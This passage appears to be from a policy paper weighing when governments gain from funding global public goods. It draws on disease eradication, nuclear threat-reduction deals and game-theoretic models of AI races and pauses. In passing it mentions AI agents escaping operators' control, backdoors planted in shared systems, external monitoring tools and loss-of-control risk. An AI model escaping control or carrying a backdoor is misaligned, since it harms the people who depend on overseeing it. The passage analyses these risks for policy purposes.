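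The donors didn't have to pay for everything because the affected countries had their own reasons to act. One calculation cited by Miller and colleagues puts India's costs at about $17 million a year and its benefits at $150 million. India had started a programme in 1959, but it failed, largely for administrative reasons. India lacked organisation and a workable strategy, and outsiders could help with both. This resembles the version of the wall game in which the small state builds its usual share and the large state pays for the rest.

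Despite gains like these, money for eradicating smallpox was hard to find. The governing assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the goal of eradication in 1959, on a Soviet proposal. According to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*, vaccinating everyone in the affected areas would have cost about $98 million, but spending in the early 1960s was around $0.5 million a year. The United States stood to save $150 million a year, but it promised serious support only in 1965, partly because President Lyndon Johnson wanted an initiative to mark International Cooperation Year.

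Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, concludes that free-riding should not, in theory, have been a problem for smallpox, but that financing was still difficult even though the global benefits were more than 400 times the cost. Doubt about whether eradication was possible probably explains some of the difficulty. WHO's malaria campaign was already in trouble, and it eventually failed after more than $2 billion of spending. But even a doubtful American official should have been interested in smallpox eradication. On the figures above, paying for the whole smallpox campaign was worthwhile for the United States if the chance of success was at least 27 percent, and the $32 million it actually paid was worthwhile if the chance was at least 3 percent.

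According to CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, the Cold War kept the United States and the Soviet Union from working together in the early years, but later gave the campaign much of its momentum because eradication served each country's own interests. The Soviet Union had promised 25 million doses of vaccine at the start. Neither country had much reason to fear that eradication would give the other an advantage, but rivals can't always assume the same about AI safety.

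### The last cases of polio

Polio shows how a weakest-link project can go wrong for a state that funds it. Miller and colleagues describe the incentives facing identical countries. If stopping a disease at home is worthwhile whatever the others do, every country does it. If it is worthwhile only once all the others have succeeded, each country needs an assurance that they will. The hardest case is when the last country would gain too little from eliminating the disease at home, even though the world would gain a lot. Barrett argues in *Global Disease Eradication* that coordination isn't enough in such cases and that eradication will generally need strong international institutions.

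In 1988, governments launched a campaign to eradicate polio worldwide by 2000. In 1997, WHO expected the remaining work to cost $1.6 billion, while GAO estimated that eradication would save Americans about $230 million a year in vaccination costs. If those savings had begun in 2005, when WHO expected to certify eradication, they would have been worth about $1.9 billion in 1997 at a 7 percent discount rate. The United States could therefore narrowly have justified paying the whole $1.6 billion alone.

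In 2004 leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano refused to take part in a polio vaccination day, claiming that the vaccine contained the AIDS virus and drugs that cause sterility. The European Union then declined to pay for the national programme because it believed the money would be wasted. Polio spread to nine countries that had been free of it. The polio campaign, which had already spent over $3 billion, had to organise extra vaccination across an area with more than 300 million people.

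According to Health Policy Watch's *Polio Eradication Imperiled by $2.3 Billion Funding Gap*, the eradication targets are now 2027 for the wild virus and 2029 for vaccine-derived strains, and the budget through 2029 has risen from $4.8 billion to $6.9 billion. If the American savings begin in 2030 instead of 2005, their value in 1997 drops from $1.9 billion to about $350 million. The savings may never arrive in full, because the live virus in the cheap oral vaccine occasionally regains its ability to paralyse, and Miller and colleagues doubted that countries could safely stop vaccinating.

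The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026) counted 48 cases worldwide by late October 2026, compared with an estimated 1,000 a day in 1988. The decline is an enormous gain for children's health, but eliminating nearly all cases brings almost none of the savings to a state that was paying so it could stop vaccinating at home.

In October 2025 the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the partnership that runs the campaign, announced a 30 percent budget cut for 2026 and a $1.7 billion gap in its funding for 2022 to 2029 (GPEI 2025). Rigby (2025) attributed the shortfall to foreign aid cuts led by the United States, though Devex reported that American funding for polio itself had so far held steady. Donors pledged $1.9 billion that December, according to Rotary BeLux's *Polio vaccination campaign*. Britain, which had given more than $1.75 billion by GPEI's count, then decided to end its direct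 funding.

Doctors quoted in *World Polio Day* (Levin, 2026) warned that Britain's withdrawal could weaken the campaign against polio when falling vaccination rates and more frequent detections of the virus in sewers were already raising the risk of an outbreak. They were campaigning for the money, but the risk to British residents belongs in the domestic benefit test. A finance ministry could reply that Britain will keep vaccinating its own children anyway and that British money can't ensure success in the last places where polio survives. This reply has some force and applies to anyone who pays for the last stage of a weakest-link good.

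A government that paid foreign AI developers to add safeguards against misuse would face a similar difficulty. If twenty developers offered equally dangerous models and nineteen accepted the money, attackers could still use the twentieth developer's model. The government also might not know how many developers it needed to persuade. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites climate experiments in which players who didn't know how much was needed to prevent a disaster largely stopped contributing, even though they wanted to prevent it.

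### Covid-19 vaccines and the Pandemic Fund

Developing a vaccine is much closer to a single-best-effort good, and the United States did not wait for others to do it. Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023) found in *US Public Investment in Development of mRNA Covid-19 Vaccines* that the federal government spent at least $31.9 billion on these vaccines up to March 2022. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the country $16 trillion. If that estimate is right, the spending paid for itself if it prevented losses equal to 0.2 percent of that amount.

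However, $29.2 billion of the money paid for doses. The research helped other countries, but the contracts also gave Americans early access to doses, and a country that relied on someone else's vaccine would have received its doses later. A state that funds a published AI safety method gets no such early access. The American effort is therefore good evidence that a large state will pay alone when it can keep part of the result, and weaker evidence that it will pay for something everyone receives at once.

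Rich countries had an economic interest in vaccinating people abroad. *The Economic Case for Global Vaccinations* (Çakmaklı, Demiralp and colleagues, 2021) combined a model of infection with data on trade among 65 countries. It estimated that even if rich countries vaccinated all their own residents, illness elsewhere would reduce foreign demand for their exports and disrupt the supply of parts to their factories. In the worst case, the world would lose about $9 trillion, and rich countries would bear up to 49 percent of the loss, or roughly $4.5 trillion. At the time, the international programme for Covid-19 tests, treatments and vaccines was about $27 billion short of its funding needs.

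The worst case was too pessimistic in assuming that poor countries would get almost no vaccine in 2021, and filling the gap would not have prevented the whole loss. But rich countries would have gained from filling it even if that had saved them only a hundredth of the $4.5 trillion. The programme never received all the money it asked for. Rich countries as a group had a strong reason to pay, but each could leave the bill to the others, and their governments gave priority to doses for their own residents.

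The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, began in 2022 as an attempt to prepare better for the next outbreak. It pays for laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff in poorer countries. These are partly a total-effort good, since each improvement catches some outbreaks, and partly a weakest-link good, since a new disease can spread from the place that is slowest to detect it. The World Bank and WHO estimated that pandemic preparedness needed about $10.5 billion a year in additional international money. By the end of 2024, donors had pledged the fund around $3 billion in total, which would cover less than four months of that need.

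The United States might have had reason to cover the whole gap alone. If a pandemic as costly as Covid-19 has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, spending $10.5 billion a year breaks even for Americans if it prevents about one in fifteen such pandemics. Nobody knows whether better laboratories abroad would achieve that, but it is plausible. In 2024 the American government offered the fund up to $667 million, a third of the $2 billion the fund was trying to raise.

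## When rivals share the benefit: spillovers and the record of nuclear assistance

A foreign laboratory that detects new diseases poses little threat to the country that funds it. AI safety research is harder to give away, because a rival state might use it to build more powerful systems or take bigger risks. The United States faced a similar choice with nuclear weapons, and repeatedly helped Moscow secure or dismantle its arsenal because Americans would be safer too.

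### What a rival gets from published research

Suppose Britain pays for research on methods for controlling AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and engineers in a rival country read the results. The rival's agents may become safer. If an agent that escaped its operators' control could do damage anywhere, people in Britain benefit too, especially if the rival's systems were dangerous to begin with. But Britain gains little if the rival would soon have found the methods anyway, or ignores them because they slow its agents down.

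The engineers may also learn how to make their agents more capable. An agent that reliably follows complicated instructions is easier to control, but also better at hacking. Britain loses if the improved agents help the rival's armed forces or take customers from British firms. It loses little if the rival already had the knowledge, and it may gain if the rival uses the agents to develop medicines that British patients can buy.

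Finally, the rival's government may become more confident in its systems. A navy that trusts its autonomous submarines not to fire by mistake may send them closer to British waters. This matters if the navy had been holding them back, but if the submarines were already there, making them more reliable only makes British sailors safer. Confidence can also help Britain if it leads the rival to choose a weaker system it understands well over a powerful one it doesn't.

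### How a safer technology can cause more disasters

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety improvement has made risky acts less dangerous. Drivers with better brakes, for instance, may drive faster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when risk compensation by rival states could cancel out the benefit of safety research.

In their model, two states race to use a new technology that would give the winner a decisive military or political advantage. Each state's knowledge starts at a low level and has a fixed chance of rising in every period, up to a maximum of level 3. Each state can see how much the other knows. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk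 of a disaster, which would hurt both sides. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster, so both states have some reason to wait.

A disaster gives each state a payoff of −1. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e*, the enmity between them, ranges from 0 to 1. If *e* is 0.3, losing the race is 30 percent as bad as the disaster. Because *e* cannot exceed 1, the model leaves out any government that would rather suffer the disaster than lose.

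A simpler case with invented numbers shows how risk compensation works. Suppose a rival can choose between a cautious version with a 1 percent risk of disaster and a powerful version that raises its chance of winning by 50 percentage points. The better chance of winning is worth 0.5 × *e* to the rival, so it chooses the powerful version if the added risk of disaster is less than 0.5 × *e*. If *e* is 0.3, the rival accepts up to 15 percentage points of added risk, for a total of 16 percent. If *e* is 0.6, it accepts up to 30 points, for a total of 31 percent.

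| Risk of the powerful version | What the rival uses if *e* = 0.3 | Actual risk | What the rival uses if *e* = 0.6 | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Cautious version | 1% | Powerful version | 20% |
| 12% | Powerful version | 12% | Powerful version | 12% |
| 0.5% | Powerful version | 0.5% | Powerful version | 0.5% |

When enmity is low, research that cuts the powerful version's risk from 20 to 12 percent raises the actual risk of disaster from 1 to 12 percent, because the rival stops being cautious. The state that paid for the research also becomes more likely to lose the race. To make disaster less likely, the research would have to bring the powerful version's risk below 1 percent. When enmity is high, the rival already uses the powerful version, so any improvement reduces the risk.

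In the full model, both states react to each other, but the results are similar. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, *e* is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If using the most powerful available version carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster, both states use it at every stage. Above that level the state that is behind holds back, and above about 20 percent the leader does too. A safety improvement that lowered this risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

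Better safety reliably lowers the total risk only once the powerful version is already safe enough for both states to use it throughout the race. Stafford and colleagues prove that this threshold exists when the two states have equal knowledge and the weaker version is safe enough and moderately effective. Their calculations show the same pattern when one state leads. The threshold rises with enmity, so safety research is less likely to backfire between bitter rivals than between mild ones. The result also holds with more than two states, and when a disaster harms mainly the state that caused it.

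Nobody has measured *e* for any real pair of governments, so the 17 and 20 percent figures can't serve as policy thresholds. A ministry can more easily find out whether its rivals are holding back. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which they say the major military powers had refrained from fielding for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial improvement in reliability might end that restraint while leaving substantial risks. But a company that was going to release its new model next month anyway isn't holding back in the first place. Risk compensation is therefore a stronger objection to sharing research on weapons than to sharing methods that make widely used systems safer.

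In the model, a rival's technical progress can also reduce the danger. If a state is hostile and somewhat behind but still has a fair chance of winning, it may gamble on using its cruder technology at once. The leader may then rush to finish before the gamble ends in disaster. If the lagging state catches up, it can compete with a version it understands better, and the total risk falls. But if enmity is moderate, or the lagging state is too far behind to win, it stays out of the race, and help would bring it in.

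This doesn't mean a leader should give its technology away, because a rival that catches up is also more likely to win. Stafford and colleagues suggest that reducing enmity may be a better policy. In their model, lower enmity never increases the risk of disaster.

### Which safety research gives the least away

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine what a state risks by working with a rival. The work could make everyone's AI more capable, or help the rival more than the state itself. It could reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in the power grid. A dishonest partner could plant a backdoor, a hidden way into a shared system.

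| Area of work | What limits the danger | What the rival could still gain |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as checking how much computing power a developer used | It confirms claims that the developer has already made | Details of chips and data-centre security |
| Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | They mostly write down what both sides know | Influence over standards that favour its own firms |
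| Infrastructure, such as research software and computer clusters | Much similar infrastructure already exists | Tools and computing power for building stronger systems |
| Evaluations | They measure a system without directly improving it | Ways to get better performance from a model, and secrets about weapons or cyberattacks |

Bucknall and colleagues think verification and protocols are the easiest areas for cooperation. They don't advise against the other two, because much depends on the project. A test for biased answers, for example, reveals far less than a test of whether a model can attack a power station.

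Evaluations can reveal ways to make models more capable, because testers must draw out a model's best performance to learn how much harm it could do. Researchers found that telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their answers on many tasks. That instruction helps anyone who wants a more capable system as much as it helps testers. A good test of a dangerous skill also gives a developer who wants that skill a way to measure progress.

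This ranking applies to cooperation, which carries more risks than publication. If Britain publishes a finished method online, it loses control over who reads it, but no foreign engineer enters a British data centre or gets a chance to plant a backdoor. Bucknall and colleagues also leave the benefits for others to study, so a ministry can't tell from their ranking which area is most worth funding. For example, agreeing on the definition of an incident reveals almost no sensitive information, but it may not prevent many incidents.

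The main counter-argument is that useful safety work often makes AI more capable. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give the kind they prefer. Developers use it to make harmful answers less common, but it also makes the model more useful to customers. The danger of making AI more capable can be a reason not to do some safety research at all, even alone.

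A sceptic could add that developers readily adopt safety methods that improve their products and tend to ignore methods that slow them down. If so, the research most likely to make a rival safer is also the most likely to make it stronger. This problem is serious for new training methods but less so for verification tools, because a government can require developers to use them even if they do nothing for the product. If a rival would have made the same improvement three months later, the state that funded it loses at most three months of advantage by publishing it.

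### Locks for Soviet bombs

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. It is an unusually clear example of a safety measure that doesn't make the underlying technology more powerful. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war that killed millions of Americans, so the United States had good reason to want better Soviet locks. Sharing the designs cost very little because the United States had already developed the technology for its own weapons.

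Bucknall and colleagues take this case from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), a study of when states transfer nuclear safety and security technology. Both governments could see the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough for Americans to explain without revealing sensitive information about their weapons. Risk compensation was also less of a concern than with a new technology, because the Soviet Union had already deployed its bombs.

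American officials later made the opposite decision about China and Pakistan. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration declined to share the locks with China in the early 1990s because it feared revealing too much about American weapons. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration had the same worry about Pakistan, as well as legal objections. Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. The United States instead spent almost $100 million on other help for Pakistan, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material.

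By then, the locks were more complex and more closely integrated with the weapons, so it was harder to explain the locks without also explaining the weapons. Many AI safety methods resemble these later locks because they change how developers train the model. A tool that monitors an agent from outside is more like the early locks.

### Paying to dismantle a rival's arsenal

After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, American politicians feared that the collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of its nuclear weapons. Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help secure and destroy them. The programme was officially called Cooperative Threat Reduction, but people usually called it Nunn–Lugar after the senators who proposed it, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (2001), Congress then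 provided around $300–400 million a year.

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2012) lists 7,619 warheads deactivated by June 2012, against a target of 9,265 by 2017. The programme had also destroyed 902 intercontinental missiles, 155 bombers and 33 ballistic missile submarines. If the Pentagon spent $350 million a year for twenty years, the total was about $7 billion, or less than $1 million per warhead even if the warheads are assigned the entire cost.

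Congress provided around $6.4 billion between 1993 and 2014 for a separate energy department programme to secure nuclear materials, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. Some of that money went to countries outside the former Soviet Union. Together, the two programmes cost roughly $13 billion.

A rough break-even calculation suggests that this was a good investment for Americans. If a stolen Soviet bomb had killed 100,000 people in an American city, the deaths alone would have been a loss of $700 billion, at $7 million per life. Leaving aside discounting, the $13 billion would break even if it lowered the chance of such an attack by about 2 percentage points over two decades. An effect of that size is plausible, because Russia's economy was extremely weak in the 1990s and press reports described Russian nuclear material on the black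 market in western Europe. Many of the destroyed weapons had also threatened the United States in particular, and William Perry, a former defense secretary, called the programme "defense by other means".

American help with dismantling missiles didn't teach Russia how to build better ones, but it might have freed Russian money for new weapons. This is crowding out again, since the United States gains nothing from paying for work that Russia would have paid for anyway. Some members of Congress questioned Russia's financial commitment and asked whether every project improved American security. Crowding out was a weak objection in the early 1990s, when Russia lacked the money and political will to do the work, but it became stronger as Russia recovered.

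The programme's work in Russia ended because Russia no longer wanted American help, not because Americans refused to pay. The Obama administration still requested around $880 million for Russia and the other former Soviet states for 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. But Russia could now afford to do much of the work itself, and its officials didn't want American contractors inside sensitive military sites. The two governments let the main agreement lapse in June 2013. They planned to continue some work on nuclear materials, but late in 2014 Russia said it would no longer accept American help in securing its weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. Congress also became less willing to spend the money after Russia's aggression against Ukraine in 2014.

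If Russia continued the work at its own expense, Americans kept much of the benefit without paying for it. But they lost the access that had let them see some of what was happening. A state that paid to improve security at a rival's AI data centres would also depend on the rival for access. It could publish a safety method without the rival's permission, although the rival would still have to choose to use it.

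### Buying the uranium

In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy fuel made from 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium taken from Russian weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads. Russia diluted the uranium until it was no longer usable in bombs, and the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) bought it and supplied it to American power companies. The US government's nuclear security agency, NNSA, monitored the conversion of about 30 tonnes a year.

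The deal ran for twenty years and cost about $8 billion, or $400,000 per warhead. Power companies would have spent much of that on fuel anyway. Occupational Health & Safety (2013) reported that the uranium had supplied nearly a tenth of American electricity. Centrus Energy's *Megatons to Megawatts* describes the purchase as costing taxpayers nothing. Centrus is USEC's successor and has an interest in saying so, and the claim leaves out the government's monitoring costs. Still, the net public cost was clearly far below $8 billion.

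Economists call the benefits of an expenditure joint products when some go only to the payer and others go to everyone. American customers got electricity from the uranium, and the whole world faced less risk that it would be stolen. Because the fuel's value covered most of the cost, the United States didn't need to show that the security benefit was worth $8 billion.

The purchase ended in December 2013 because Russia had delivered everything it had promised. World Nuclear News' *Megatons to Megawatts program concludes* reported that USEC would keep buying Russian fuel under a new contract, but from ordinary commercial production. The trade continued without the disarmament, even though Russia still had weapons-grade uranium. A government can't rely on commercial interest to produce a safety benefit unless the contract requires it. An American agency that bought AI services abroad, for example,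 could make independent safety tests a condition of sale.

### When to publish, share selectively or withhold

A state should decide whether to share a research result by comparing what it gains from a safer rival with what it loses from a stronger or bolder one. This choice can also determine whether the research is worth funding. For example, if a project costs 10 and produces a method worth 8 when used only at home, it is worth funding only if sharing the method adds a net benefit of more than 2.

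| What the state does | Value at home | Gain from a safer rival | Loss from a stronger or bolder rival | Net result after the cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds the method | 8 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Publishes everything | 8 | 5 | 6 | −3 |
| Shares a restricted version | 8 | 4 | 1 | +1 |

The project fails the domestic benefit test if the state keeps the method secret, and it fails by a wider margin if the state publishes everything. It passes only if the state can separate most of the safety benefit from most of the danger. If full publication caused a loss of only 1, the state should publish everything, for a net gain of 2.

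Publication should be the default for methods that make a system easier to check or control but barely more capable, provided that rivals already use such systems or the method removes most of the danger. Verification tools often meet this condition. Publication also lets outside researchers find mistakes and makes the methods available to developers at home and in friendly countries.

Selective sharing makes sense when the useful part of a result can be separated from the dangerous part. An evaluator could publish how well a model carries out cyberattacks but give the exact prompts only to the developer and trusted laboratories. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, similarly allowed only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. A state can also ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022)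 models a pact in which a leading state shares some discoveries and the lagging state agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology.

A state should withhold a result if it mainly makes systems more powerful, or if it would make a dangerous system just safe enough for a cautious rival to start using it. In the second case, Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers may do better to wait to share the result until they have reduced the danger substantially. They could also make a weaker system safer, to give states a reason to choose it over the powerful one.

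A more hostile rival is more likely to be taking the risk already, so a pure safety improvement is less likely to embolden it. But any capability it gains does more harm to the state that paid. With its most hostile rivals, a state should therefore freely share safety measures that are like simple locks on a weapon, but strictly limit help that would improve the weapon itself.

Secrecy is worth less if the rival can steal the result or is about to discover it. Keeping a method secret for six months may protect a lead, but once the rival has the dangerous part of the method, the state should release the safety part too.

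## Slowing down alone

Some AI safety measures only require a state to spend money, while others slow its AI companies down. If the state hires more model testers, its companies can go on building at the same speed. If it orders them to stop training stronger models for six months, a rival that keeps training gains on them. Companies face the same choice with their chips. A company that moves chips from serving customers to safety research loses revenue, but if it takes them from the research that makes its models stronger, it falls behind its rivals.

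American policy in late 2026 accepts safety measures but not a slowdown. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that September. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI (Gan, 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*). In the same month, President Trump rejected calls to slow down because he sees AI as a contest with China, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

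### Earlier models of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of this problem, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Each team starts with a fixed capability and chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, and whether there is a disaster depends on how careful the winner is. As in Stafford and colleagues' later model, the enmity *e* measures how bad losing the race is compared with a disaster.

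If everyone can see that the leader is ahead by *Δ*, the leader can raise its level of care to *Δ*/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, that level is 0.5, so a disaster happens half the time. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by cutting its own precautions and winning. A smaller lead therefore means less care. Roussel and colleagues also highlight the model's result that knowing more about a rival's progress can make a disaster more likely.

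Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) examined that result further in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* by varying what each state knows about the other's capabilities and how decisive the race is. In both papers, the states choose how careful to be while their underlying capabilities stay fixed. Neither paper estimates how many months a government could stop before a rival caught up.

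### How long a leader can stop

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries month by month. The leader starts with an AI system that can automate machine learning engineering and, at full speed, takes 18 months to reach one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Stronger AI systems speed up the research, so the second half of this progress takes only about three months.

Safety knowledge builds up over the same period. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. Some of the danger comes from using a powerful system and continues every month. The rest comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. A pause stops only the danger from training, but it gives researchers time to reduce both.

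The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up knowledge from the leader. In the simplest version, its monthly progress is

*a* + *δG*,

where *a* is what it achieves by itself, *G* is its distance behind the leader, and *δ* is the share of that distance it closes each month through diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months.

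Suppose the follower is 30 points behind, gains 1 point a month by itself and closes another 13 percent of the remaining gap each month by copying. At first it gains 4.9 points a month, which would close the gap in about six months if it continued. But the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so with 10 points to go it gains only 2.3 a month. The whole catch-up takes about 12 months.

In Gan's full model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader because Gan set the diffusion rate to match an estimate in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. That estimate puts China four to eight months behind the United States and about a year from catching up if American companies stopped. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) uses a similar lead of around seven months.

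In the model, the estimate implies that about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. If the follower kept pace entirely through its own research, it would catch up in only six months.

The table shows how likely a catastrophe is under several American policies if China is the follower and keeps racing. In the first column of results, the danger ends everywhere once either country finishes. In the second, each country's programme remains dangerous until that country itself finishes.

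| What the leader does | Danger ends with the first finisher | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Moves compute from customers to safety research | 57% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of compute throughout, with 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |

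These figures describe an invented scenario. They start from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe in the leader's programme if it runs at full speed, a number the AI Futures Project offered "for the sake of example" while stressing its uncertainty. Gan chose several other inputs, including how fast safety knowledge grows.

The policy in the second row costs money but does not shorten the leader's lead. It lowers the risk in the first column by 23 percentage points, so a government should adopt it before considering a pause. The fourth row shows that a pause achieves little if nobody uses it for safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly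 reduce the risk.

The case for pausing alone depends heavily on which column is right. A 12-month pause cuts the risk by 51 points in the first column and by 5 in the second. For the first column, Gan assumes that the winner ends the danger from the other country's programme, perhaps by intervening against it, but the model includes no mechanism for this.

### Rules that lower the risk at home and raise it worldwide

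A government could slow its companies without stopping them by capping the risk they may run each month or by letting them use only older models for their research. In Gan's example, if the leader were alone in the world, the cap would cut its risk from 75 to 65 percent, and the older-models rule would cut it to 68 percent. But with a follower racing, the cap raises the worldwide risk from 80 to 97 percent, and the older-models rule raises it to 87 percent.

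Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when its systems are most capable. This gives the follower time to build equally powerful systems with less safety knowledge. The follower's share of the worldwide risk rises from 13 points in an open race to 47 under the ceiling. A fixed limit on research spreads the delay more evenly, which is why the last policy in the table does better.

This result conflicts with the advice of the AI Futures Project, which prefers a risk ceiling. It argues that time is most valuable late in the process, when capable AI systems can help with safety research. That is a good argument for a country without rivals. For a country with a rival, the argument depends on whether the government raises the ceiling when the rival speeds up, as the AI Futures Project recommends. In Gan's model, the follower races at full speed whatever happens, and the leader keeps to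 its rule.

### If both countries stop

Over the first year, a mutual pause is barely safer than pausing alone. In Gan's example, the risk after 12 months is 27 percent if both countries pause and 29 percent if only the leader does, assuming the danger ends once the first country finishes. But a leader that pauses alone has to restart by month 12 or lose its lead, while two countries that pause together can keep waiting. After 24 months of a mutual pause, the risk falls to 7 percent.

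Each country would still be tempted to cheat on a mutual pause. In the example, the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance that the other side doesn't answer is worth 3.2. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, both countries go back to racing. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 percent, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5.

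Inspectors have less time to detect cheating as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding computing power and a country that starts cheating later can move faster. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspections therefore have to become more intensive, and they eventually cost more than the pause is worth. In the example, the two countries can sustain a mutual pause until month 18.9.

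That date is very sensitive to the inputs. Halving the cost of inspections moves it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost means the pause never starts. Gan acknowledges that the values placed on survival and strategic control are not based on evidence.

The payoffs also assume a much milder danger than the rest of the paper. When Gan uses the paper's risks, the pause is sustainable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by restarting a race that carries an 80 percent risk, so its threat to restart isn't believable. A country that pauses alone has the same problem. The AI Futures Project says the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead, but the more dangerous Americans think the race is, the less willing they should be to rejoin it.

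### What a year of delay costs

Delay has a downside even without a rival, because people wait longer for whatever good AI would do. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he still wants to slow down.

Jones, the economist who modelled safety spending, had earlier weighed growth against extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, using AI makes incomes grow by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. If society stops using it, both the growth and the danger end. Society should continue as long as

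*g* > *δ* × *v*,

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* here is the yearly risk, and *v* is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones starts *v* at 6, so the right-hand side is 6 percent and society continues. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

In Jones's model, when to stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. With one common assumption (logarithmic utility), society should continue for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. If extra money loses its value faster, society should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 percent. Jones also finds that people should accept more risk if AI lengthens their lives, because AI would then save lives as well as endanger them. The model has no rival countries,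 and stopping doesn't make AI any safer later, so it is more useful for estimating the losses from delay than for judging a pause.

A finance ministry could make a rough estimate of the cost of a one-year pause. If stronger AI would add 1 percentage point a year to American growth, the delay would leave national income about 1 percent lower in every later year, a loss of $310 billion a year. At a 7 percent discount rate, those losses are worth about $4.4 trillion today. Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures value a cut of 0.1 percentage points in catastrophe risk at $646 billion, so the pause would have to cut the risk by about 0.7 points to justify its cost, around 450 times the cut required of the $10 billion research programme. If AI would add 8 points to growth instead of 1, the pause would have to cut the risk by 5.5 points.

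Delay could also lead to deaths by holding back medical treatments. About 3 million Americans die each year. If treatments held back for a year would have prevented 5 percent of those deaths, 150,000 more people would die, not far below the 181,500 expected American lives that a 0.1-point cut in risk would save. Most of the people who died would be old, so the loss in years of life would be smaller than this comparison suggests.

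### When one state should pause anyway

Roussel and colleagues calculate when a state should pause even if its rival keeps racing. In their model, a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a winner that paused has none. The table applies their formula to three countries, assuming that the winner takes everything and that a small advantage in capability usually decides the race. The last column shows how bad a catastrophe must be, relative to the benefit of winning, for pausing alone to be worthwhile.

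| Chance of winning if both race | Chance of winning after pausing alone | Risk of catastrophe after pausing alone | Required cost of catastrophe (winning = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 5% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 18% | 12% | 8.9 |
| 10% | 2% | 15% | 16.8 |

A country far ahead in the AI race will probably still win if it pauses, so whether there is a catastrophe depends mostly on how careful that country is. If a country far behind pauses, the risk barely changes, because its rival will probably win and cause any catastrophe that occurs.

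The domestic benefit test can express these ratios in money. At $7 million a life, a catastrophe that killed five people in nine would cost Americans about 40 years of national income. If the United States has a 90 percent chance of winning, it should pause alone unless winning is worth more than those 40 years of income. If its chance is 50 percent, it should keep racing if winning is worth more than about five years of income. Some officials might value winning more highly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

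Pausing alone is therefore in a country's interest only if it has a long lead, spends the pause on safety research, and can restart before its rival catches up. Its own programme must also be the source of much of the risk, and the reduction in risk must be worth more than a year of AI's benefits. Among today's states, only the United States seems likely to have a long enough lead.

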